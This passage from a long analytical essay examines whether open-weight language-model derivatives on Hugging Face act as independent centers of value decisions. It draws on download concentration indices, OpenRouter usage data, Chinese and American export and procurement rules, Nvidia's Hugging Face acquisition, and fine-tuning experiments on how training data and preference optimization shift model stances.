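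Derivatives also have shorter descriptions. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's. Short, automatically generated cards rarely explain what the new training data contained, which makes it hard to tell whether the maker made any choice about values. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that when developers publish weights without data or code, their decisions become the defaults downstream.

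### Who gets credit for a download

Family trees count models but don't weight them by use, so researchers turn to downloads, which are a rough substitute at best. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, uses the company's internal logs. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

Raw download counts are misleading because they include automated downloads. The researchers counted one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The cutoff removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. For most trends, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models after people stop using them.

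They then measured concentration with two indices from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared shares. Three developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have an HHI of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and a monopoly has an HHI of 1. The effective number of competitors, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same index, about 2.6 in this example. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants, from 0 when everyone has the same share to 1 when one has everything.

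The HHI and the Gini coefficient can differ sharply. If ten developers share all downloads equally, the HHI is 0.1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 990 hobbyists then upload models that nobody downloads, the HHI stays at 0.1 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.99. Anyone can upload a model for free, so a high Gini coefficient on Hugging Face is almost guaranteed. The HHI is therefore a better measure of whether a few developers dominate.

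Both indexes depend on who gets the credit when someone downloads a derivative. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit its uploader and sometimes the developer of its base model. They call the second rule recursive model attribution and consider both rules valid, but neither quite fits the question of value authority. Suppose that of 100 downloads, 40 are of a company's original model, 35 are of a compressed copy that someone else uploaded, and 25 are of a version that a university retrained on its own ranked answers.

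| Rule for credit | Company | Copier | University | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the uploader | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0.345 | 2.9 |
| To the base developer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To whoever last set the values | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0.625 | 1.6 |

The uploader rule counts the copier as a separate center, and the base-developer rule leaves out the university. The rule in the last row would suit this dispute best, but applying it requires knowing which derivatives changed the model's values, and download logs don't record that.

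### The old leaders lose ground

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that by 2025 the three had become marginal, even when downloads of derivatives were credited to the developers of their base models. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 had risen from about 20% to more than half. Among the most-downloaded models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users, who upload under their own names with no organisation behind them, rose from 16.5% to 38.7%.

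Much of this shift began with image models. After Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was released in 2022, thousands of hobbyists made adapters for particular artistic styles. Even in 2025, text generators accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in the sample, and much of the rest went to models that classify text, search it, or produce images. Large companies lost real control when many people began making image styles, and images can offend, but this is weak evidence about who decides what assistants say.

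The concentration indices began to rise again in 2025. Among models released in the previous year, with downloads credited to the uploader, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's model group) together had 14% of downloads. China as a whole had 17.1%, and the United States had 15.8%.

Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries, who make other people's models easier to run. Three organisations that mainly repackage models in different formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any base developer. These organisations have the role of copier in the table above. They have some power over values because they can decide which models ordinary users are able to run, but they don't usually retrain the models.

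This makes the fall of the old leaders harder to interpret. Crediting the base developer should remove intermediaries from the count, but Longpre and colleagues recorded which model derives from which only for a sample of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Outside that sample, small repackagers may have kept credit that belonged to somebody else, so the measured share of developers beyond the top 20 may be too high.

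### Newer counts

The data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* end in August 2025, and Hugging Face has grown since. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports about 2.56 million model repositories in a 2026 snapshot. Hugging Face's March 2026 survey found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads. It also states that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, take 49.6% of downloads, a figure that the Open Source Initiative repeats. But Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for their sample of 2,875 models, which they built by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. The survey may have confused that sample with the 200 most popular models overall.

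A later analysis by the company covers January to August 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short news summary, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, and models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date. Models that small are mostly too weak to serve as general assistants.

The best recent figures for language models come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT and counts the derivatives that name one of them as their base. The report leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads. It also leaves out copies repackaged for local use, which would inflate the number of fine-tunes. The remaining derivatives are closer to the set of models whose values somebody might have changed.

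These derivatives cluster around one developer at a time, but the leading developer has changed. The French company Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was 11%. With the remaining 20% spread among other developers, the HHI for that month is about 0.5 and the effective number of base developers is about two. Qwen had a major release that February, so 69% may be a high point, but its share was at least 40% over the preceding months.

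Longpre and colleagues' finding that downloads had dispersed differs from Lambert and Brand's results mostly because the two studies count different models. Longpre and colleagues include image, speech and search models, whereas Lambert and Brand count only language models, which matter most for values. There is good evidence for concentration among language models, since most people who make a new derivative in a given month start from the work of one or two companies.

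The turnover slightly supports the other side. The leading base model changed twice in just over two years, so derivative makers as a group are evidently willing to switch suppliers. This isn't enough to meet the persistence test, because the people who made Llama derivatives in 2024 may not be the ones making Qwen derivatives in 2026, and the counts don't show whether anyone who switched kept the old model's values.

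### How early models shape later ones

A long line of derivatives can also preserve a design choice from one early model. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it, whether or not those traits were common in the original population. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) looked for the same pattern in the July 2025 data that Laufer and colleagues had collected, using the ability to handle images as well as text as the trait.

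He found that vision-language ability almost never arose through ordinary fine-tuning. A few founding models introduced it, and their descendants inherited it. Of 22,928 fine-tuning links whose parent was a text generator, only 50 (0.218%) led to a vision-language model. Of the 1,063 links that led to a vision-language model, 1,005 (94.5%) started from a parent that was already one. About 60% of all vision-language models had no recorded parent, although some of these probably had one that their makers didn't list.

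Founders differed greatly in influence. In Cebrian's ranking of vision-language parents, a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver comes first with 28.2% of the links, and the top three together have 48.9%. The shares of the fifteen parents he lists add up to 100%, so they appear to be proportions of these fifteen rather than of the whole sample, which would overstate the concentration. The effective number of founding models, computed from these shares, is about eight. Four of the fifteen are Alibaba's and six are Google's, including a compressed copy that someone else made of a Google model. Grouping the models by original developer lowers the effective number to between four and five. Over time the founders became somewhat more diverse.

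Values may not spread the same way. Few people add vision to a text model because it takes new components and a different kind of training data. Changing a model's opinion on gambling takes only new examples, so founder effects in values should be strongest on questions that later developers never think about.

### From derivatives to value decisions

Quantizations do not count as separate value centers. Merges are a doubtful case, because a merge may combine its parents' values in a new way but adds no new training examples. For each kind of derivative, the table gives the number in Cebrian's data, counted as links from text-generating parents, and the share of 2025 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample that went to models made by the corresponding method.

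| Type | Links from text generators, July 2025 | Share of 2025 downloads, all kinds of model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 22,928 | 6.5% (training on instructions only) |
| Adapter | 97 | 8.8% (includes similar low-cost methods) |
| Merge | 11,594 | 1.3% |
| Quantization | 10,487 | 12.2% |

The two columns measure different things, and neither is precise. The adapter count is far too low given how often adapters are downloaded, so most adapters probably lack the labels needed to appear in the data. Merge links overstate the number of merged models because one merge can have several parents. Quantizations are also hard to count. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that Hugging Face has no single marker for them, so it identifies them by searching names and labels for terms such as "4bit" and excluding "unquantized".

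Totals for a whole model family vary even more. Hugging Face's survey counts more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, more than Google and Meta combined, and over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen label is included.

Derivatives whose makers removed safety refusals certainly reflect a choice about values. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies, 52% of which came from three accounts.

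A worked example shows how quickly a large total can shrink. It starts with all 45,106 links in the table and makes two subtractions using Cebrian's counts. The records don't contain the proportions needed for the last three steps, so the example uses two invented sets, one pessimistic about the plural layer and one generous.

| Step | Pessimistic | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| All links from text-generating parents | 45,106 | 45,106 |
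| Remove quantizations | 34,619 | 34,619 |
| Remove merges, which add no new examples | 23,025 | 23,025 |
| Keep those whose training data bear on values (10% or 30%) | about 2,300 | about 6,900 |
| Count several uploads of one project once (4 or 2 uploads each) | about 580 | about 3,450 |
| Keep makers who chose their own value-laden data (a quarter or a half) | about 140 | about 1,700 |

The fourth step removes models trained only for a skill. The fifth adjusts for makers who upload several sizes or stages of one model. The last step accounts for shared training data. A maker who trains on a popular public set of ranked answers adopts the judgment of whoever compiled it, so a hundred fine-tunes on the same set amount to roughly one value decision, made by someone who may never have uploaded a model.

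Between 0.3% and 4% of the original links remain after these cuts. The range is wide mainly because the share of fine-tunes whose data bear on values is so uncertain. A researcher could narrow it by reading a random sample of model cards and training sets. Some of the cuts are also debatable. For example, a merge of a devout model and a secular one may express a position found in neither parent, and its maker may have intended that.

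Even 140 separate value decisions would contradict the strict concentration claim, if the resulting models really do answer differently from their base models. The weaker claim would still largely hold. If new derivatives cluster as Lambert and Brand's do, most of those 140 makers would have started from one or two companies' models, and their derivatives would probably give the same answers as those models on every question they weren't trained for.

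## Who uses open models, and who controls access to them

A single download may lead to one evening's test or to a service that answers a million questions a day. Usage records come closer to the reach test because they show which models produce answers. The best public records come from services that pass developers' requests on to models. In mid-2026 these records showed open-weight models well ahead of closed ones, but they leave out ChatGPT and other assistants that people use directly.

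### Open models lead on one marketplace

OpenRouter is an online marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. It measures use in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read and write. In a weekly snapshot in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that went to named models. Their share was about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarizes a report by the browser maker Mozilla. By the time of Mozilla's report, the seven most-used models all had open weights. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, attributes the change to Chinese developers, whose open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March 2026 to more than half by the summer.

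These figures all come from OpenRouter's data, so they aren't independent evidence. Their publishers also have interests in the market. OpenRouter earns money when developers use many models instead of one. Tunguz is a venture investor, Asplund writes for the private-company research firm Sacra, and Mozilla signed a public letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

The sample is a bigger problem, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models and so are more likely than most to try a cheap new one. Asplund distinguishes marketplaces like OpenRouter from public gateways such as Vercel, and from gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls. OpenRouter's figures leave out a bank that contracts directly with Anthropic and a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines, so they miss some open use as well as a great deal of closed use.

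A short calculation shows how little the 69% says about AI use as a whole. Let w be OpenRouter's share of all AI tokens and s the open-weight share everywhere else. The open-weight share of all use is then

0.691w + s(1 − w).

If w is 2% (an invented figure), the total is about 11% when s is 10% and about 31% when s is 30%. The total depends almost entirely on s, and routing data contain no information about s.

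Token counts are also a poor measure of who encounters a model's opinions. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to over 50% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, and that agents, programs in which a model carries out many steps by itself, now produce more than half of the output. Free promotions of a MiniMax model added to the volume. A coding agent that reads 50,000 tokens at each of 40 steps uses two million tokens, as many as 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and it may never address a question on which people disagree.

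Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models spread. If open models' tokens cost a fifth as much as closed models' tokens, a 69.1% share of tokens would amount to only about 31% of spending.

None of these sources separates modified models from developers' own releases. According to Tunguz, the leading open models came first from DeepSeek, then from MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), and later from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. All six companies build base models. The swing on OpenRouter therefore shifted influence from American base-model builders to Chinese ones, and makers of modified models had no visible role in it.

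Some derivatives may have many users who don't appear in marketplace data, since a company that retrains a model for its own staff has no reason to send requests through a marketplace. The closest available figure is for downloads, where models fine-tuned on instructions had 6.5% of the 2025 total in Longpre and colleagues' sample. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, counts more than 200,000 companies that use Hugging Face to find, test, customize and deploy AI, but does not say how many of them customize anything. Open-weight models as a class pass the reach test among developers, but it is still unclear whether derivatives do, as the plural-layer claim requires.

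### Who publishes base models, and why

Developers can build derivatives only from models whose weights have been published. Meta's Llama models were the most common starting point in 2024, but the company's new flagship, Muse Spark, whose April 2026 debut Axios covered, is closed. In August Meta released a separate open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese developers have published stronger models more steadily. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August.

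In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. NeuronFeed reports a four-point gap on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with Claude Opus 5 at 61 and Kimi K3 at 57. By late September the company had revised the index and scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, while SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models in that comparison. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, since Kimi K3 went from 57 to 44, so the wider gap may come from the new mix of tests as well as from better closed models.

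Makers who need only an adequate model can tolerate such a delay, but they too depend on the next release to keep up.

Closed developers have some influence over how fast open ones follow. American companies accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of copying their models through distillation (The National, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October. They include lower quotas for suspect accounts and a block on editing conversation records, which limits how much of the model's reasoning users can extract. Anthropic says the measures cut extractable reasoning text by 90% to 99%. If distillation explains much of the open developers' progress, the gap between open and closed models should now widen. If the gap stays at about four months, the open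 developers' own research probably matters more.

Laufer and colleagues' bargaining model does not explain why a company would pay to train a model and then give it away. Nvidia's behaviour suggests one reason. Zhou argues that Nvidia gains when open models spread, because more people then need chips to run them. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. It has also funded Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, and The Indian Express (2026) observes that such funding helps these companies keep buying Nvidia's chips. The supply of American base models therefore depends partly on Nvidia's judgment that free models sell hardware, and Nvidia could change that judgment.

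### Old weights stay, new ones may not come

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour for every user overnight by changing the weights. Each copy of published weights runs without any connection to the developer and can be copied again, so deleting the original from a repository does not affect the others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that governments have to look for other points at which to act.

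Hardware sets a practical limit on this permanence. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses only 23 billion for each query. This reduces computation, but the next query may need different parameters, so the machines normally keep all 501 billion in memory. That takes about a terabyte at 16 bits per parameter and about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model of two trillion parameters takes a terabyte even at 4 bits. Few people own such machines, so someone who wants to retrain the strongest open models will usually rent them and depend on a cloud company instead of the developer. The cloud company can refuse service but can't alter a copy that the customer has stored elsewhere.

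A maker cannot simply move an adapter to a new base model. The adapter does not fit a model of a different shape, and on an unrelated model of the same shape it would adjust weights that play a different role. A full fine-tune has the same problem because its changes work only with the weights it started from. The maker can reuse the training data, the ranked answers and the method on a new base, but must pay for the training again and check whether the new model has the intended values. A group that kept only its finished weights would fail the persistence test once its base became too old to be useful.

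A company may also stop releasing the weights of its new models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba issued the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights in autumn 2026, so nobody outside the company can download or customize the full version. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen was the base for 69% of new language-model derivatives in February 2026. Those derivatives still work, and Ding and Anderson don't suggest that Alibaba has withdrawn earlier releases. But anyone who expected to upgrade to the new flagship now has to use a smaller or older Qwen model or change supplier.

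Developers can also shape the models that they do release. Tencent cut the offensive hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If such a model has open weights, its derivatives start without those abilities. Few people will mind losing abilities that help attackers break into computers, but a developer could remove anything else it didn't want others to build on in the same way.

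### China's draft export licences

The Chinese developers made these changes after their government proposed to control the export of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published 40 proposed additions to China's list of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions.

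- Training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). No released Chinese model is thought to reach this. The largest, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Epoch AI counts four such Chinese models since mid-2024, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- The model is among the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, safety, training efficiency, volume of use or similar measures. The draft names no ranking body, and different rankings often disagree.

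The last condition makes it hard to predict which models the rule would cover, because a fairly weak model could qualify through heavy use alone. Most models small enough to retrain on a single machine would meet none of the three conditions.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

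Open releases might continue under the new system. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary, notes that the ministries plan automatic licences for open-source releases but warns companies not to treat the plan as law. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they export. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public comment ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from an American law firm, described both the list of technologies and the range of activities requiring registration as unsettled.

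The draft rules would not restrict access through websites, mobile apps and programming interfaces, even to models that fall under the controls. A foreign company could therefore still query a Chinese model that it could not download. The rules will change little if Beijing grants licences freely, but if it refuses many of them, foreign users of the largest Chinese models will be in the same position as users of closed American models.

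### American restrictions and the July letter

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a parallel argument in Washington about whether to let Chinese models in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was reviewing whether Chinese developers had trained on stolen American intellectual property, and companies began to fear an outright ban. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 start-ups, wrote to the government to oppose a ban. The group argued that it would weaken American start-ups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

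Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) followed two days later. This open letter compares open-weight models to the open-source software of the 1980s, on which much of the internet now runs. Twenty-five companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers, including OpenAI, which signed later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was not among the signers that Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) listed in late July.

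The letter argues that open weights let universities, public institutions and small firms build on advanced models without training their own. Customers who can run a model themselves are harder to lock in, and rival suppliers of chips, hosting and applications can compete for their business. The letter calls distillation a legitimate technique and asks the government to pursue theft directly. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post* reports its claim that closed models create "single points of failure" by concentrating development and oversight in a few companies. Business Standard notes an admission that developers have limited control over released weights and that modified versions can be hard to trace, risks the signers would address with targeted safeguards.

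Many of the signers profit from what the letter recommends. Huang has said that wider adoption of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for Nvidia's chips. That doesn't make the lock-in argument wrong, and customers benefit from competition whoever lobbies for it. The argument about single points of failure is weaker than it looks. Open weights help by letting outsiders inspect and repair a model. But when two thirds of new derivatives start from one company's models, an unnoticed flaw in those models spreads among open models too.

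By mid-October the United States had imposed no general ban. Zhou describes two proposals that would restrict government use, neither of which Congress had passed. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from certain foreign developers, or software built on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would do the same for the Department of Defense and lists ten Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi.

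The defence bill would also extend the ban to any model "substantially derived" from a listed developer's system through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. This is meant to stop suppliers from renaming a Chinese model or changing it slightly. But the ban would also cover a university that thoroughly changed Qwen's views by retraining it on the university's own ranked answers, just as it would cover someone who only compressed the model. The bill in effect adopts a strong version of the inheritance argument, in which a model's ancestry determines what it is. Enforcement would also be difficult because records of ancestry are unreliable.

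The effect could reach well beyond the Pentagon. Zhou expects firms that sell to federal agencies or work in regulated industries to rely less on Chinese models even without a general ban. Those firms would then choose from a much smaller set of American and European base models, which helps explain why Nvidia is paying for new ones.

### The company that owns the repository

Most derivatives reach other people through Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. According to Huang's announcement, the platform has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

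He also promised that Hugging Face will support models from every builder and that developers will choose their own models, software, cloud services and hardware. He said they won't need Nvidia's chips to build on the platform or deploy through it. Critics on social media, whom The Indian Express quotes in general terms, replied that Nvidia could leave all these choices open and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware.

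The same reasoning applies to models as well as chips. Huang's post does not cover how the site orders search results, which models it recommends, which version a download button offers first, or what content it removes. An owner who changed any of these would affect which models people try, even with all 3 million still available. The effect would be strongest for small derivatives, whose makers have no advertising and rely on visitors finding their models. Nvidia also has a stake in which models people choose. It calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data on the platform, with more than 500 models, and it funds several other developers whose releases compete there.

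On 28 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Justice Department wants to know whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, adds that officials have also asked whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and also covers its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which carries the Reuters report, cautions that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

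Huang, who made the promise, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Colette Kress took over as interim chief, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his company would keep working for open AI whoever led Nvidia. The companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), published after the resignation. Huang's pledge in a blog post does not bind his successors, and no antitrust authority has announced a binding condition for approving the sale.

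Owning the repository doesn't give Nvidia power over models people have already downloaded. Makers can also put their files on another site, though they would lose the audience, the download history and the links between derivatives and their bases. Hugging Face therefore controls the reach of derivatives more than their independence, which makes it a different kind of gatekeeper from a base developer.

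### Rules without an agreed rule-maker

Base developers use licences to set rules for derivatives. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that open weights don't always come with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute a model. A licence may limit behaviour by forbidding certain uses. Gemma's ban on sexual chatbots, for example, does not stop a maker from changing the model's position on euthanasia or taxes. The ban is also hard to enforce because the weights are on other people's machines, so Google has to find and sue makers who drop its terms.

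A polycentric order needs shared rules, and licences, repository policies and public law were the obvious candidates. In 2026 different bodies write them, with different aims. China's draft would determine which weights may leave the country, and the American bills would determine which models a government supplier's model may derive from. A company that sells chips and publishes models will soon control Hugging Face's policies. A developer in Nairobi who retrains Qwen for Swahili speakers could be affected by all of these rules but had no part in writing any. The rules also fail Aligica and Tarko's condition that people subject to them can roughly foresee the consequences, because export thresholds are unsettled and two bills are pending.

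The July letters are better evidence of adjustment among centers. Within one week, more than 200 start-ups and a group of large companies organised to defend their common interest in open weights, and competitors such as Nvidia's customers and suppliers signed the same text. The signatories agreed on what to ask of the government, but neither letter covered what makers of derivatives would need to agree on, such as how to record a model's parent and what its new training changed.

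## Experiments that train one base model in different ways

The technical side of the independence test is whether a base developer's values survive retraining. Open weights let researchers check this directly by training copies of one base model on different material, asking every copy the same value-laden questions and comparing their value profiles. Because all the copies went through the same pretraining, the differences between them come from the later training, apart from some random variation between runs. If the copies still answer alike, either the base model determined the answers or the training sets pushed them in the same direction.

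### How instruction data set a model's positions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four pretrained models through post-training. Two were Llama-3 models from Meta, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two were Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion. They ran supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, and measured every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) along the way.

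Their questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded the prompts as questions, and a clustering program grouped them by subject. The researchers then picked 11 topics on which people disagree, among them abortion, immigration, the death penalty and religion, and drew 50 questions from each, 550 in all. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o read the answers and gave a probability that each one supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on topic T is then a set of three numbers, one for each stance s:

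v(T)ₛ = average of p(s | x, y, T) over all questions x on the topic and all answers y.

The drift between two points in training, t and t′, is the difference

Mₛ = v(T)ₛ at t′ − v(T)ₛ at t.

The three shares add up to 1, so the three drifts add up to 0. If a model's answers on immigration went from 40% neutral, 40% supportive and 20% opposed to 78%, 15% and 7% (invented figures), the drifts would be +0.38, −0.25 and −0.13. Stance refers to the topic, not the wording, so a "yes" to a question about stopping immigration counts as opposition to immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

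The supervised fine-tuning used two popular public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, and its English part supplied about 256,000 examples. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, which an older OpenAI model wrote after seeing 175 instructions and answers written by people. The compilers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not set out to teach a position on anything.

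Training the same base model on the two sets nevertheless produced different values. On immigration, the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers rose by 0.38 after WildChat and by 0.01 after Alpaca, which instead raised the supportive share by 0.15. Under WildChat, the neutral share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training, or roughly 70,000 conversations. On the other topics too, models trained on WildChat were more neutral and models trained on Alpaca were more supportive. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability did not suffer.

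The content of the two sets explains the difference fairly well. When Bhatia and colleagues searched each set for examples close to their questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. They also looked at a sample of 500 neutral WildChat exchanges and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced answer. Much of what Llama learned as neutrality on immigration was therefore the habit of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 of declining to answer. The position came neither from Meta, which built the base, nor from any deliberate choice by the people who trained it further. (WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca, which may account for some of the difference in the size of the drifts, though not in their direction.)

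The earlier estimate of how many derivatives involve a value decision excluded models trained only for a skill. Some of those models may well answer value questions differently from their base, although nobody decided they should. Such models count towards divergence, but it is harder to call their makers independent centers of decision.

### When ranked answers change a stance

The next experiment started from the fine-tuned models and applied preference optimization with two standard sets of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, of about 61,000 pairs each. The researchers compared three methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the method already described, with a fitted scoring function and a penalty for straying. DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate scoring function. It defines the score of an answer A as

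r(A) = β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)),

where π₀(A) is the probability that the model gave to the answer before this stage, π(A) is its probability now, and β is a constant. DPO puts this score into the same formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B. With β at 0.1, the value in these experiments, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other has a score gap of 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14. That implies a preference of only 53%, so training continues to push. SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the comparison with the starting model and requires only that the preferred answer beat the other by a fixed margin.

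Preference optimization on standard datasets seems to have moved values less, and less consistently, than supervised fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it caused little or no drift, but their results are more mixed. On abortion, the changes under UltraFeedback were at most 0.13, but SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. Those increases are not trivial compared with the 0.38 change from WildChat.

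Their explanation is that the ranked answers barely differ in values. In most pairs from both sets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. For example, when raters choose the clearer of two neutral answers about abortion, their choice doesn't train the model to take a side.

To test this, the researchers had another Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained each model twice, once with the supporting answer ranked higher and once with the order reversed. The table gives the results on immigration for Llama-3-3B after training on WildChat.

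| Method | Rise in supportive share after training to support | Rise in opposed share after training to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |

DPO with fewer than ten thousand preference pairs overturned much of what supervised fine-tuning had set. On abortion, the opposed share rose by 0.90 in one version and the supportive share rose by 0.84 in the other. Deliberate training can therefore put models built on the same base on opposite sides of a moral question, which is the strongest experimental support here for the technical half of the independence test.

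The evidence for the ranking of the methods is weaker. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for straying from the starting model, and SimPO's to its margin, because training has little left to correct once the margin is reached. But they used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, twenty times higher for DPO than for the other two. Their separate checks varied the penalty, β and the margin, but these do not rule out the learning rate as the cause. The explanation based on similar answers also fits DPO better than SimPO, which moved support for immigration by 0.18 on the ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, about as much as on the purpose-built ones.

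The tables of drifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical in every cell. Two different models could not have produced this, so at least one table is probably a copying error. The large PPO effects that contradict the general conclusion, such as a rise of 0.37 in opposition to immigration, appear in these tables. On the topic of racism, training Llama-3-3B to prefer answers that oppose it raised measured *support* by 0.18 and opposition by only 0.15. GPT-4o may sometimes have counted an answer against racism as supporting "the topic". Stance labels work better for immigration than for subjects that hardly anyone openly favours.

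### The same ranked answers on two bases

The detailed results for the WildChat-trained models also allow the reverse comparison, where the training is the same and the base model differs. Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B were trained on the same conversations and then on the same preference pairs with DPO. The averages below are simple means over the 11 topics.

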